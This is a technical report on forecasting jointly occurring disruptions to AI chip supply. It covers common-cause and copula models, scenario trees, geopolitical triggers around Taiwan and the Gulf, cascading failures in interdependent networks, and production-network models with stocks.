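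## Estimating how likely disruptions are to coincide

A forecaster could multiply the 5 per cent annual chance of a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz by the 6 per cent chance of a blockade of Taiwan. The answer is 0.3 per cent, or one double crisis in about 330 years. That is correct only if a blockade is no more likely in a year with a Gulf closure than in any other year. The rule that always holds is

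P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B in a year when A happens. Each further hazard adds a term that depends on all the earlier ones, so the errors multiply. If B is three times as likely as usual once A has happened, and C is seven times as likely once both have, the simple product understates the chance of all three by a factor of 21.

Forecasters have three main ways to get the conditional probabilities. They can derive them from an event that several hazards share (a common-cause model), join the separate probabilities with a formula (a copula), or ask people to estimate them directly (a scenario tree).

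### Common-cause models

Nuclear safety engineers use common-cause models because a plant's backup pumps offer little protection if one flood can stop them all. *Estimators for the binomial failure rate common cause model* describes a version by the engineer Vesely, in which random shocks hit every component in a system and each component then fails with the same probability. Components can also fail on their own.

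Suppose three hazards each have a 10 per cent annual chance. If they are independent:

- all three strike in 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent of years
- at least two strike in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent
- at least one strikes in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent

Now add a shared event with a 4 per cent annual chance. In a year when it happens, each hazard strikes with probability 0.8. To keep every hazard at 10 per cent overall, the forecaster has to lower its chance in the other years to some value b:

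0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × b = 0.10, so b = 7.08 per cent

Each figure is then a weighted average of the two kinds of year:

- all three: 0.04 × 0.8³ + 0.96 × 0.0708³ = 2.1 per cent
- at least two: 0.04 × 0.896 + 0.96 × 0.0143 = 5.0 per cent
- at least one: 1 − (0.04 × 0.2³ + 0.96 × 0.9292³) = 23.0 per cent

The shared event makes the worst case about 20 times more likely. It also raises the chance of a year without any disruption from 72.9 to 77.0 per cent. The average number of hazards per year is still 0.3, but they are concentrated in fewer years, with more of them in each. A long quiet spell is therefore poor evidence of safety. The chance of ten years in a row without a disruption is 7 per cent in the correlated case and 4 per cent in the independent one.

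Correlation can reduce the average amount of lost production because outages overlap. Suppose all three inputs are essential and each hazard cuts off its input for three months. If outages in the independent case never overlap, the average loss is 0.3 outages a year × 3 months = 0.9 months a year. The shared event triggers 2.4 hazards on average, which would stop production for about seven months if they came in sequence. Because they happen at the same time, they stop it for about three, and the average annual loss falls to 0.73 months.

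Correlation does harm mainly by exhausting buffers and slowing recovery. Utilities short of gas bid for the same spare cargoes, damaged plants wait for the same toolmakers' engineers, and a memory maker can't cover for a rival that has also shut. In the example, correlation makes things worse on average if the joint outage lasts a little over seven months or longer, instead of three.

To use this model, a forecaster needs the frequency of the shared event and the chance that it triggers each hazard. Engineers estimate these from records of how many components failed together, but the records may not show whether a single failure came from a shared shock or happened on its own. AI chip supply has no such record, so the 4 per cent is a judgement, and the estimated chance that all three hazards coincide is almost proportional to it. That chance is 1.1 per cent if the shared event has a 2 per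 cent chance, and 4.1 per cent if it has an 8 per cent chance.

The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The simplest one in a table from MIT OpenCourseWare is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause disables every component. Its parameter β is the share of each component's failures that come from shared causes. In the example, β is 0.32 because the shared event accounts for 3.2 of each hazard's 10 percentage points, and the model raises the estimated chance of all three hazards coinciding from 2.1 to 3.2 per cent.

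Another common version, the alpha factor model, relies on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures, as O'Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. This works for identical pumps, but a gas terminal and a packaging plant have little in common, so a forecaster should give each hazard its own trigger probability instead of the uniform 0.8.

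If the timing of outages matters, the forecaster can use the Marshall–Olkin model, which *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) sets out. Each hazard strikes when its own trigger or a shared shock occurs, whichever comes first, and the waiting time for each is random. If two hazards' own triggers have rates λ₁ and λ₂ and the shock has rate λ₀, the correlation between the hazards' strike times is λ₀ / (λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂). If each hazard has a 10 per cent chance of striking in a year, including through the shock, and the shock has a 4 per cent chance, the correlation is only 0.24. Even when the correlation is low, the worst case can be many times more likely than if the hazards were independent.

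### Copulas

Real outages vary in length, and a copula can take that into account. It is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. Sklar's theorem, the result behind it, is

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F₁(x₁) is the chance that the first outage lasts no longer than x₁, and likewise for the others. The copula C combines these chances into the chance that every outage stays within its limit. A forecaster can therefore estimate each hazard separately and then choose C.

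The Gaussian copula models the dependence between hazards by giving each one a hidden stress level. These levels follow correlated bell curves, and a hazard strikes when its level passes a threshold. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) uses this method to calculate the probability that several lines in a power grid fail together.

In the three-hazard example, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.47 gives any two hazards the same 3.0 per cent chance of striking together as the shared event does. The other results still differ:

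| Model | All three | At least two | At least one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazards | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Shared event, 4% a year | 2.1% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian copula matched to the same pairs | 1.4% | 6.4% | 22.3% | 77.7% |

Data on pairs of hazards can't show which of the last two rows is right. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) used counterexamples to argue against the wider habit of treating correlation as a full description of dependence. They traced the errors to people applying properties of the normal distribution and related distributions to risks that don't follow those distributions.

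The gap is larger for severe outages. With the same Gaussian copula, a one-in-ten-year outage of one input coincides with a one-in-ten-year outage of another 30 per cent of the time. For one-in-1,000-year outages, the figure is about 4.5 per cent, and it approaches zero as the outages get more extreme. This limit is called the tail dependence. A Student's t copula, which comes from a distribution with heavier extremes, has a tail dependence above zero. With the same correlation and three degrees of freedom (a low setting, which makes the extremes heavy), it is about 29 per cent.

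Choosing between a Gaussian and a Student's copula from data is hard even in finance, where records are long. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, tested pairs drawn from six currencies, six metals and 22 large American stocks. Most currency and stock pairs were compatible with the Gaussian copula, but most metal pairs weren't. A Student's copula with enough degrees of freedom also fitted the currencies and stocks, and for strongly correlated assets the Gaussian copula could miss three out of five joint extremes. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) recommends a different family, extreme-value copulas, for rare events such as natural disasters.

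Dependence can also make disruptions less likely to coincide. *Assessing univariate and bivariate risks of late-frost and drought using vine copulas* (2023) studied two threats to plants in Bavaria. Some places with a high chance of both frost and drought individually had almost no chance of the two in the same year. The rank correlation between them, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.14 in 2003 and +0.12 in 2020, so even its sign changed.

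Fitting a copula takes many paired observations, and there are almost none for extreme outages in chip supply. Forecasters are better off using copulas to test how much their estimates change under different assumptions. If a conclusion holds under a Gaussian copula but fails under a Student's t copula, it depends on how strongly extreme outages tend to coincide, which nobody has measured.

### Scenario trees

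A scenario tree starts with one event and branches into what might follow, with a conditional probability on each branch. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to build these trees from experts' judgements. They describe the trees as simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams where each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it.

A case study on the risk that AI destroys humanity involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then put the four most informative nearer-term questions to the public as conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of the final outcome if the earlier event happens and the chance if it doesn't.

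The same method suits supply shocks because it requires no history of joint failures, only people who understand how the shocks are linked. It also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual chance of a blockade of Taiwan at 6 per cent and that of a mineral cut-off that halts an AI chip line at 5 per cent. The forecaster also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would impose such a cut-off if a blockade happened. Blockade years then account for 0.06 × 0.6 = 3.6 of the 5 percentage points, which leaves only a 1.5 per cent chance of a cut-off in a year without a blockade.

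A forecaster who thinks 1.5 per cent is too low for the chance of a supply shock in a year without a blockade has to raise the total. That is the better correction here, because the 5 per cent estimate came from eight past supply shocks, none of which happened during a blockade, so it applies only to years without one. With a 6 per cent chance of a blockade and a 60 per cent chance of a shock if one occurs, the total is 0.06 × 0.6 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 8.3 per cent. Any estimate based on a period without the shared cause, here a blockade, needs the same adjustment before it goes into a joint model.

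An event tree with ten yes-or-no events has 1,024 paths, so forecasters prune it and may remove an important outcome they didn't expect. They also tend to assign too much probability to vivid scenarios. The conditional estimates are hard to check, since nobody can score a forecast about a year with a blockade until a blockade happens.

### Events that would hit several inputs at once

A blockade of Taiwan is the clearest common cause. It would stop finished processors from leaving, halt nearly all advanced packaging, and keep out the gas tankers that supply the island's power stations. Cables might survive, but repair ships couldn't reach them safely, so faults that normally take weeks to fix would accumulate. The trigger probability is lower for cables than for chips, packaging and gas, where it is close to 1. A forecaster should model those three as a single event.

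In a Gulf war, gas and helium supplies would fail together because Qatar extracts its helium while processing natural gas. The war would also affect finance. Gulf governments' investment funds hold stakes in AI developers and data-centre projects, and they might need the money at home. Expensive oil would raise inflation, and with it the cost of borrowing to build data centres. These financial effects would arrive later than a fuel shortage and would not disrupt fabs already running, but they could cut orders for new chips.

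A trade rupture between the United States and China would hit both minerals and equipment. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated the supply of each input is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a single supplier. Gallium production scored about 9,800, while cobalt refining and the processing of rare earths and graphite scored from about 6,200 to 8,600. China dominates all four, so one decision in Beijing could cut them off at once. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing such an input, and that a higher price would barely matter because the input is a small part of the final cost.

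The US government can also restrict equipment. Samsung and SK hynix both run memory plants in China that depend on American tools, and new controls could stop the companies from upgrading or repairing those plants.

Distance offers little protection against a wave of cyberattacks, because power grids, ports and chip plants in different countries run some of the same software. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry malware spread through TSMC's plants in Taiwan and took about three days to clear. It reached plants in separate cities through the company's network, whereas an earthquake model would treat those plants as partly independent. An essay in the online magazine Domino Theory argues that a narrow AI-assisted attack could disrupt TSMC without the political cost of military force. A wave of criminal attacks would probably cause many short outages, while a state could save its attacks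 to use alongside a blockade.

These causes are also linked to one another. A blockade would almost certainly cause a trade rupture, but most trade ruptures wouldn't lead to a blockade. Domino Theory describes a feedback loop in which competition over AI and military tension around Taiwan accelerate each other. Its main example is from 2022, when China simulated a blockade in military drills in August and the US imposed chip controls in October, though it notes that neither event necessarily caused the other.

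### Whether one crisis invites another

A war in one region might also tempt a government elsewhere to act. In November 2026 Robert Kagan of the Brookings Institution warned that Russia and China could exploit the strain the Iran conflict had put on American forces, according to International Business Times' *Russia and China May See a Weakened Trump as Their Chance* (2026). The Star's *Washington’s transactional Taiwan policy puts Indo-Pacific at risk, ex-US officials warn* (2026) quotes a former American commander who thinks the United States has "not been in a weaker position in the western Pacific".

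Military evidence partly supports the idea that a war in the Middle East could tempt China to move against Taiwan. *China-Taiwan Window* (2026), a personal analysis from the fourth week of the war, found one American carrier group left in the western Pacific, where defending Taiwan would typically need at least three. The United States had moved missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East and fired about 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles in 72 hours. Replacing them at the production rate of 90 to 100 a year would take more than four years. Any temptation would therefore outlast the war, and counting only crises in the same calendar year would miss some of the risk.

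The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. *China-Taiwan Window* lists cases such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary during the Suez crisis of 1956, but several of its other examples fit poorly. No other crisis was occupying Britain when Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 coincided with an Olympics and an American election campaign. Because the list includes only coincidences, it also leaves out wars during which no other crisis began.

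A fairer test starts with the crises and checks whether the United States was at war when each began. The four Taiwan Strait crises began in 1954, 1958, 1995 and 2022. The United States was fighting a major war in 37 of the 77 years from 1950 to 2026 (Korea, Vietnam, the 1990–91 Gulf war, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Iran), and none of the crises began in those years. If the timing were unrelated, that would happen about 7 per cent of the time, since (40/77)⁴ ≈ 0.07. This is slight evidence against the claim, but it depends on what counts as a major war. The 1958 crisis began less than six weeks after American marines landed in Lebanon, and Mao presented the shelling partly as support for the Arab countries. Counting 1958 as a war year removes most of the pattern.

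Recent evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Taiwan's annual threat review found that Beijing was tightening its control of the air and sea around the island and learning from the problems the United States faced in Iran (Blanchard 2026, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*). Admiral Samuel Paparo, the top American commander in the Pacific, warns that China is growing more confident it can take Taiwan but plays down 2027 as a deadline (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

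US officials, however, consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to a Reuters report quoted in Strom's *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (2026). They point to delays caused by the military purge and to Beijing's interest in the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They also think China has concluded from Ukraine and Iran that any attack would have to be quick. If so, the Gulf war may have made an invasion less attractive even as it drew American forces away.

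*China-Taiwan Window* similarly distinguishes between kinds of pressure. China was mediating in the Iran war and would have lost that role by attacking Taiwan, but coast guard inspections would have harmed it much less. For March to December 2026, the paper estimated a 35 to 45 per cent chance of intensified harassment, 10 to 15 per cent for selective interception of gas shipments, 3 to 5 per cent for a full blockade and 1 to 2 per cent for an invasion. The blockade estimate is equivalent to about 4 to 6 per cent over a full year, no higher than the ordinary 6 per cent estimate. China's permanent patrols east of Taiwan since June fit the forecast of harassment.

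On this evidence, a forecaster might raise the chance of a blockade from 6 to 9 per cent in the year of a Gulf war and the year or two after it, and leave the chance of an invasion unchanged. The probability of a Hormuz closure and a blockade in the same year then rises from 0.3 to 0.45 per cent. That change is modest, and the war matters at least as much because it could make a blockade more damaging. If a blockade began during a Hormuz closure, Taiwan might start with less than its usual eleven days of gas in storage.

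## Modelling failures that spread between dependent networks

If a blockade began when Taiwan's gas tanks were half empty, the power grid would be affected first. Phone networks, ports and chip plants all need electricity, and the grid's operators need phone and data links to run it, so a power failure could disrupt communications and that disruption could make the power failure worse. A joint probability covers only the start of such an event, so a forecaster also needs a model of these dependencies to estimate how far the damage spreads.

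Physicists study a simplified version of this problem with *interdependent networks*, two or more networks in which parts of one can't work unless parts of another do. They mainly use percolation theory, which describes how a network breaks into disconnected pieces as parts of it fail. Their best-known result is that two such networks can withstand heavy damage, then collapse completely after slightly more. If AI chip supply behaved like that, doubling a shock could do far more than double the harm.

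### Running the cascade

The standard model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). It has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A might be a power grid and B the communications system that controls it. Links join the nodes within each network at random, and k is the average number of links per node. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other.

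A working node must also belong to its network's *main cluster*, the largest group of nodes that all have a path to one another. The cascade runs as follows:

1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, leaving a fraction p. Their partners in B fail too.
2. Find A's main cluster. Nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. Find B's main cluster among the nodes that remain. Nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in A.
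4. Return to A and repeat until no more nodes fail.

If k = 4 and the initial damage removes 30 per cent of the nodes, A's main cluster in a very large network holds 65 per cent of its original nodes. Passing the damage to B cuts that to 59 per cent, passing it back to A cuts it to 57 per cent, and the cascade stops at about 56 per cent.

With 40 per cent removed, the same procedure leaves 53 per cent of the nodes working after the first step, then 43, 39 and 36. The losses shrink until around the eighth step, when the loss per step is only about 1.5 percentage points and about 30 per cent of the nodes still work. The losses then grow again. After the fourteenth step 11 per cent of the nodes still work, and after the fifteenth no main cluster remains.

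Buldyrev and colleagues found the same long plateau when they simulated networks of 128,000 nodes with damage close to the critical level. Some runs settled there and others went on to collapse. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) explains that the plateau exists because each failure causes about one more on average, so the number of new failures stays level. An observer would see the damage slow down and could easily mistake that for the end of the cascade. A few repairs made at that stage could stop it.

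### Why the collapse is sudden

The end state follows from a short formula. Let P be the fraction of all nodes that still work. A node has k neighbours on average, and each is in the main cluster with probability P. In a large random network, the chance that none of them is in the cluster is exp(−kP). A node in a single network therefore survives if the initial damage missed it and at least one neighbour is in the cluster:

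P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

In the coupled system, a node needs a working neighbour in each of the two networks, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

This derivation comes from Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, and it gives the same answer as the longer theory of Buldyrev and colleagues. For k = 4, the two formulas give these results:

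| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

P is on both sides of each formula, so a solution is a point where the curve given by the right-hand side crosses the line y = P. For a single network, the curve rises steeply from zero. As p falls, the crossing point moves smoothly down and reaches zero at p = 1/k. With k = 4, the network survives until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes.

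Squaring the bracket makes the curve start out flat, because when few nodes are working, a node is unlikely to have a working neighbour in one network and very unlikely to have one in both. The curve is S-shaped. It crosses the line at two positive points when p is high and at none when p is low. In between there is one value of p at which it only touches the line:

p = 2.4554/k, where P = 1.2564/k

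For k = 4, p = 0.614 and P = 0.31. Once the initial damage passes 38.6 per cent, the working share drops from 31 per cent to zero, with no stable state in between.

Adding more networks makes the system more fragile. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, showed that for n networks the bracket is raised to the power n instead of 2. With k = 4, the damage needed to cause collapse falls from 39 per cent for two networks to 23 per cent for three, 12 for four and 4 for five. Six networks would collapse even without damage. The six stages of AI compute, from logic wafers to power, do hold together, so either companies have more than four links each or, more probably, few of the dependencies are total.

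A single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random damage well, because most failures hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this advantage reverses when networks are coupled. A hub's partner may be a minor node in the other network, and when that node fails, the hub fails with it.

### Backup, distance and repair

Most real nodes can manage for a while without a partner. A phone mast has batteries and a data centre has diesel generators. *Interdependent networks* (2010) showed that as fewer nodes depend on a partner, the sudden collapse eventually becomes a smooth decline. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013), in *Percolation of a general network of networks*, give a formula that covers this case when damage hits both networks equally. If q is the share of nodes in each network that need a partner, then for two networks

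P = ½ p(1 − exp(−kP)) × [1 − q + √((1 − q)² + 4qP)]

When q = 1 and k = 4, both networks collapse once each has lost about 22 per cent of its nodes. This is less than the 38.6 per cent above because the initial damage now hits both networks. When q = 0.5, the working share declines smoothly and reaches zero only after each network has lost half its nodes. The collapse is sudden only when q exceeds (k + 1 − √(2k + 1))/k, which is one half for k = 4.

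Backup does much more good when it protects the best-connected nodes than when it protects nodes at random, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Buldyrev and Havlin, two of the model's creators. In another variant, described in *Multilayer Networks* (2013), a node has several supporters in the other network and fails only when it has lost them all. The extra supporters help much less if one event can disable them all.

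The distance between dependent nodes also affects how a system collapses. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) models two square grids in which each node's partner in the other grid lies within a distance r. If r is zero, the grids are identical, damage to one causes no further damage to the other, and the system survives until it has lost about 41 per cent of its nodes. As r grows to about eight grid spacings, the collapse begins after fewer losses but stays gradual.

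When grid networks depend on each other and partner nodes can be more than a critical distance apart, a hole that opens by chance spreads until everything has failed. If partners can be anywhere, the grids collapse after losing only 17 per cent of their nodes. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that even a small share of such long-range dependencies is enough to cause an abrupt collapse.

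Gross and colleagues also describe an intermediate regime in which the system withstands scattered damage but not concentrated damage. A hole larger than a critical radius destroys the entire system, and that radius doesn't grow with the size of the system. An earthquake or a missile strike causes concentrated damage, so counting the facilities it hit can understate the danger.

Son and colleagues disputed the general claim that coupling makes a collapse abrupt. They confirmed an abrupt collapse for random networks, but when they coupled two grids, each with random links missing, the main cluster shrank continuously to zero, and less sharply than in a single grid. In their model, each node is in the same place as its partner, so failures never travel far. Valdez and colleagues point out that grids with short-range dependencies behave the same way. Radicchi (2015) found in *Percolation in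 real interdependent networks* that the decline is also continuous when the two networks share most of their links.

Coupling between networks therefore makes collapse sudden mainly when failures can spread over long distances. The AI compute supply chain has long-distance dependencies, since a plant in Tainan relies on machines from the Netherlands and a server factory in Mexico relies on chips from Taiwan. In that one respect, it resembles the version of the model that collapses suddenly.

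None of these versions lets anyone repair the damage. Valdez and colleagues describe a model in which crews bring back failed nodes at the edge of the main cluster, and above a certain success rate the whole system recovers. The crews themselves need working roads, phones and power, however. Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, model this by making the repair rate in one network fall with the damage to another:

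repair rate = normal rate × (1 − α × share of the supporting network that is down)

To test the idea, they collected records of more than five million American power cuts in 2019. During a tropical storm around Houston that September, crews fixed over 95 per cent of outages more than 30 km from a flooded road within ten hours, but only 60 per cent of those less than 5 km from one. Because the delay was so local, a general shortage of crews can't explain it. The model fit their data on the worst disruptions across the country best at α = 1, its strongest coupling. At that value, a repair that normally takes eight weeks would take about thirteen if 40 per cent of the supporting network were down.

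### How well the model fits power grids

Havlin, Buldyrev and others used the September 2003 blackout in Italy to introduce their model of failures spreading between dependent networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes a failed power station shutting down the communication servers that depended on it, which shut down more power stations, and so on. Danziger and Barabási re-examined the sequence of events and concluded that the communication failures prolonged the recovery by stopping operators from talking to one another, but did not knock out more of the grid. They also said that, after a decade of research, they knew of no convincing evidence that failures in the grid cause this kind of domino effect in other infrastructure.

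The Texas power cuts of February 2021 come closer to a failure that spreads back and forth between dependent networks. The cuts shut down gas wells and compressors that supplied power stations, which deepened the shortage that had caused the cuts. Frozen equipment caused much of the shortage, so this feedback worsened the crisis but was not its main cause.

The percolation model also misrepresents how a grid fails. When a power line trips, its current shifts to parallel lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Operators sometimes split a grid into islands to stop a cascade, but in the model every node outside the main cluster has failed.

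Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much modelling details matter by simulating Poland's 2,383-node power grid coupled to a communications network. In the percolation model, more coupling always made the system more fragile. When they added a simple calculation of power flows and let the communications network control the grid, more coupling made the system sturdier, because operators could see an overload and cut demand before it spread. More coupling increased fragility again only in an extreme version, which Korkali and colleagues regard as unrealistic, where losing a communications node immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place.

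Valdez and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the original model "cannot be directly applied" to a grid and its control system, and that such models show possible behaviour rather than predict what a particular system will do. They add that control system failures have often played a crucial part in real blackouts.

The cleanest confirmation of the model is a laboratory experiment, described by Gross and colleagues, with two superconducting networks stacked with a material between them that blocks electricity but conducts heat. Each network on its own loses superconductivity gradually as it warms. When the networks are stacked, the parts of one that stop superconducting give off heat that warms the other, and both lose superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature.

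Of the systems that AI compute relies on, power grids coupled to communications networks still fit the model best. Both networks have thousands of nodes, and a node that loses its connection usually stops working. A forecaster applying the model there can ask how many substations have control equipment without its own batteries, or how many gas terminals and pumping stations would stop in a blackout. If fewer than about half the nodes would fail immediately without their partner, a sudden collapse through this mechanism is unlikely, though the exact threshold depends on how well connected the networks are.

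### How well it fits AI compute

The chip supply chain is a much worse match, partly because it is small. Of the thousands of organisations that Cen and colleagues mapped, only a few dozen could halt AI chip production within months by failing. The collapse threshold is sharp only for very large networks, and Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that its width is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes. If 40 critical firms each had a 38.6 per cent chance of failing, usually between 12 and 18 of them would fail, or 30 to 45 per cent, which is well to either side of the collapse point.

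The firms also differ greatly in importance, so which ones fail matters far more than how many. In a random network of 40 nodes, losing any one is a loss of 2.5 per cent. Losing TSMC would stop most AI chip production, whatever the other 39 firms did, while losing one of several server makers might have no visible effect.

The most important difference between the model and the chip supply chain may be the direction of the dependencies. In the model, the two networks depend on each other, and this feedback causes the collapse. A chip plant needs a gas terminal, but the terminal does not need the plant. If B depends on A but A does not depend on B, the cascade stops after two steps. With k = 4 and 40 per cent of A's nodes removed, A keeps 53 per cent of its nodes and B keeps 43 per cent, whereas both keep none when the dependence is two-way.

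Chip production has some dependency loops. Lithography machines and power-station controls contain chips, so a long shortage could eventually slow the supply of equipment for making chips and powering the plants. That would take many months, though, and chipmakers could give those customers priority because they need few chips.

Membership of the main cluster is also a poor measure of output. Halving the supply of high-bandwidth memory would halve the number of AI processors that packagers could finish, but every firm in the chain would still be connected to every other. The model would also count a Korean memory plant as failed if it lost all contact with Taiwan, even though the plant could keep making and storing memory.

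The model also ignores timing, because percolation models are static and remove all the failing parts at once, as *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) points out. They therefore leave out buffers, higher bids and repairs, any of which could carry chipmakers through a short interruption. Models that track inventories and prices capture these responses better.

Danziger and Barabási's version carries over more easily because it concerns how long repairs take. After a large earthquake in Taiwan, engineers would need electricity, water, open roads and spare parts from abroad to restart a plant. Damage to any of these would lengthen the stoppage even if it caused no new failures. A forecaster could include this by lengthening the expected outage in scenarios where several systems fail together, but would have to judge the size of the adjustment, since the American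 data cover power cuts that crews fixed in hours or days.

### Thresholds and fat tails

A forecaster can use the idea of a threshold without believing the exact figure of 38.6 per cent. Suppose a shock is equally likely to disable 30 or 40 per cent of a fully coupled system with k = 4. The average shock is 35 per cent, which would leave 46 per cent of the system working. But a 30 per cent shock would leave 56 per cent working and a 40 per cent shock would leave nothing, so the average outcome is only 28 per cent. Putting an average shock into a model with a threshold therefore gives the wrong average outcome, and even the correct figure of 28 per cent matches neither possible result.

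A forecast is better if it reports the chance of passing the threshold and the loss on each side of it. In AI compute, a plausible threshold is the point where a shock outlasts stocks or where the remaining suppliers can no longer cover for the missing one. Forecasters can estimate a range for each from industry data, but can't calculate either from a percolation formula.

Cascades also tend to have *fat tails*, so very large losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The sizes of real blackouts roughly follow a power law, according to Valdez and colleagues. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) reports something similar for supply chains. It uses Ecuador's 2015 tax records to reconstruct a supply network of 86,385 firms, simulates the loss of production when two firms fail at the same time,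 and divides that loss by the sum of the losses each firm would have caused alone.

For most pairs the ratio was about 1. Only 0.14 per cent of a random sample of two million pairs had a ratio above 4, but beyond that level the numbers fell slowly, with pairs becoming about 3.5 times rarer each time the ratio doubled. In the worst case, two firms whose separate failures would have reduced output by less than 0.4 per cent in total reduced it by 94 per cent when they failed together, because one was a small supplier to a critical company and the other was a large firm in the same industry that would otherwise have replaced that supplier.

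These extreme pairs raised the average loss from a double failure by only 0.71 per cent, so leaving them out would barely change a forecast of average losses. The random sample contained no pair that severely disrupted the whole network. Fialkowski and colleagues found such pairs by knocking out hundreds of firms at once and then narrowing the list to the ones responsible. A simulation of AI chip supply that draws its failures at random would miss them too, and wars and export bans do not hit firms at random. The method would suit a map of chip suppliers, but the losses it gives are upper limits, because the model leaves out inventories, price changes and the time firms have to find new suppliers.

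## Modelling stocks, substitutes and bidding in supply chains

When a delivery fails to arrive, companies run down their stocks, look for another supplier, or outbid other buyers. The simulation of Ecuador's firms left out these responses, but economists can add all three to a *production network*, in which a link between two firms means that one buys from the other.

These models began with the question of whether shocks to single industries can cause swings in a whole economy's output. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that they can when one industry supplies all the others, because a shock to that industry affects the rest, however many there are. Macroeconomists had previously argued that such shocks average out, since in an economy with n industries and independent shocks, the swings in total output shrink in proportion to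 1/√n.

They then mapped purchases among 474 American industries in 1997 and found a network closer to that star shape than to an even web. If shocks averaged out, dividing an economy into 100 times as many industries would reduce the swings to a tenth of their size. At the rate they estimated, it would reduce them by half at most. TSMC's place in AI chips is close to the centre of a star. But this result concerns ordinary ups and downs, and a forecaster also needs to know what happens when most of an input disappears.

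### The scarcest input

The simplest assumption, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is that a firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions:

output = the smallest of (amount available ÷ amount needed per unit), across all inputs

NVIDIA's B300 uses two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. A packaging plant with 2,000 dies and 6,400 stacks can therefore make 800 chips, and extra dies won't help. In this model, a 20 per cent shortage of memory cuts output by 20 per cent, whereas in the percolation model the plant either works or fails.

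Most firms can operate without some of the things they buy. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) divides a firm's inputs into essential and non-essential. A tyre maker stops without rubber, which is essential, but can go without consultants for a while. If a firm could still produce 70 per cent of its normal output with no non-essential inputs, losing half of them would reduce its output to 85 per cent of normal.

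A systemic-risk index based on this rule covers 91,595 Hungarian firms and uses 2017 tax records of who paid whom. The calculation shuts one firm, cuts its customers' output and its suppliers' sales, and passes the cuts on to their customers and suppliers until nothing changes. The firm's index is the share of national output affected.

For 99.8 per cent of firms, less than 1 per cent of output was at risk if the firm stopped, but 32 firms each put about 23 per cent at risk. Roughly two-thirds of the 32 depend on one another so heavily that if one stops, they all do. The others, many of them small, supply this core. Only 20 of the 32 firms in the top group in 2016 were still in it a year later.

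In a variant where every input is essential to every firm, 66 firms each put about 42 per cent of output at risk. When no input is essential, the top group disappears. The results therefore depend heavily on which inputs are treated as essential. Diem and colleagues decided this by industry code, treating physical goods as essential to manufacturers and services as non-essential. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) uses a survey of which inputs industries can't replace at short notice. A forecaster would want the same survey for chip plants, because an industry code can't distinguish a gas that etches wafers from one a plant could do without for a month.

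### Stocks

Suppose a production line needs 100 units of memory a week and holds 400 in stock. Supply falls by 40 per cent for 20 weeks. The line takes 40 units a week from its stock, so it runs normally for 400 ÷ 40 = 10 weeks and then at 60 units a week for the other ten. It loses 400 of 2,000 units, or 20 per cent. Without the stock it would have lost 40 per cent. In general, if the shock outlasts the stock,

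share of output lost = size of the cut − stock ÷ (weekly need × weeks)

Four weeks' worth of stock lasts four weeks if supply stops completely, ten weeks if supply falls by 40 per cent, and 40 weeks if it falls by 10 per cent.

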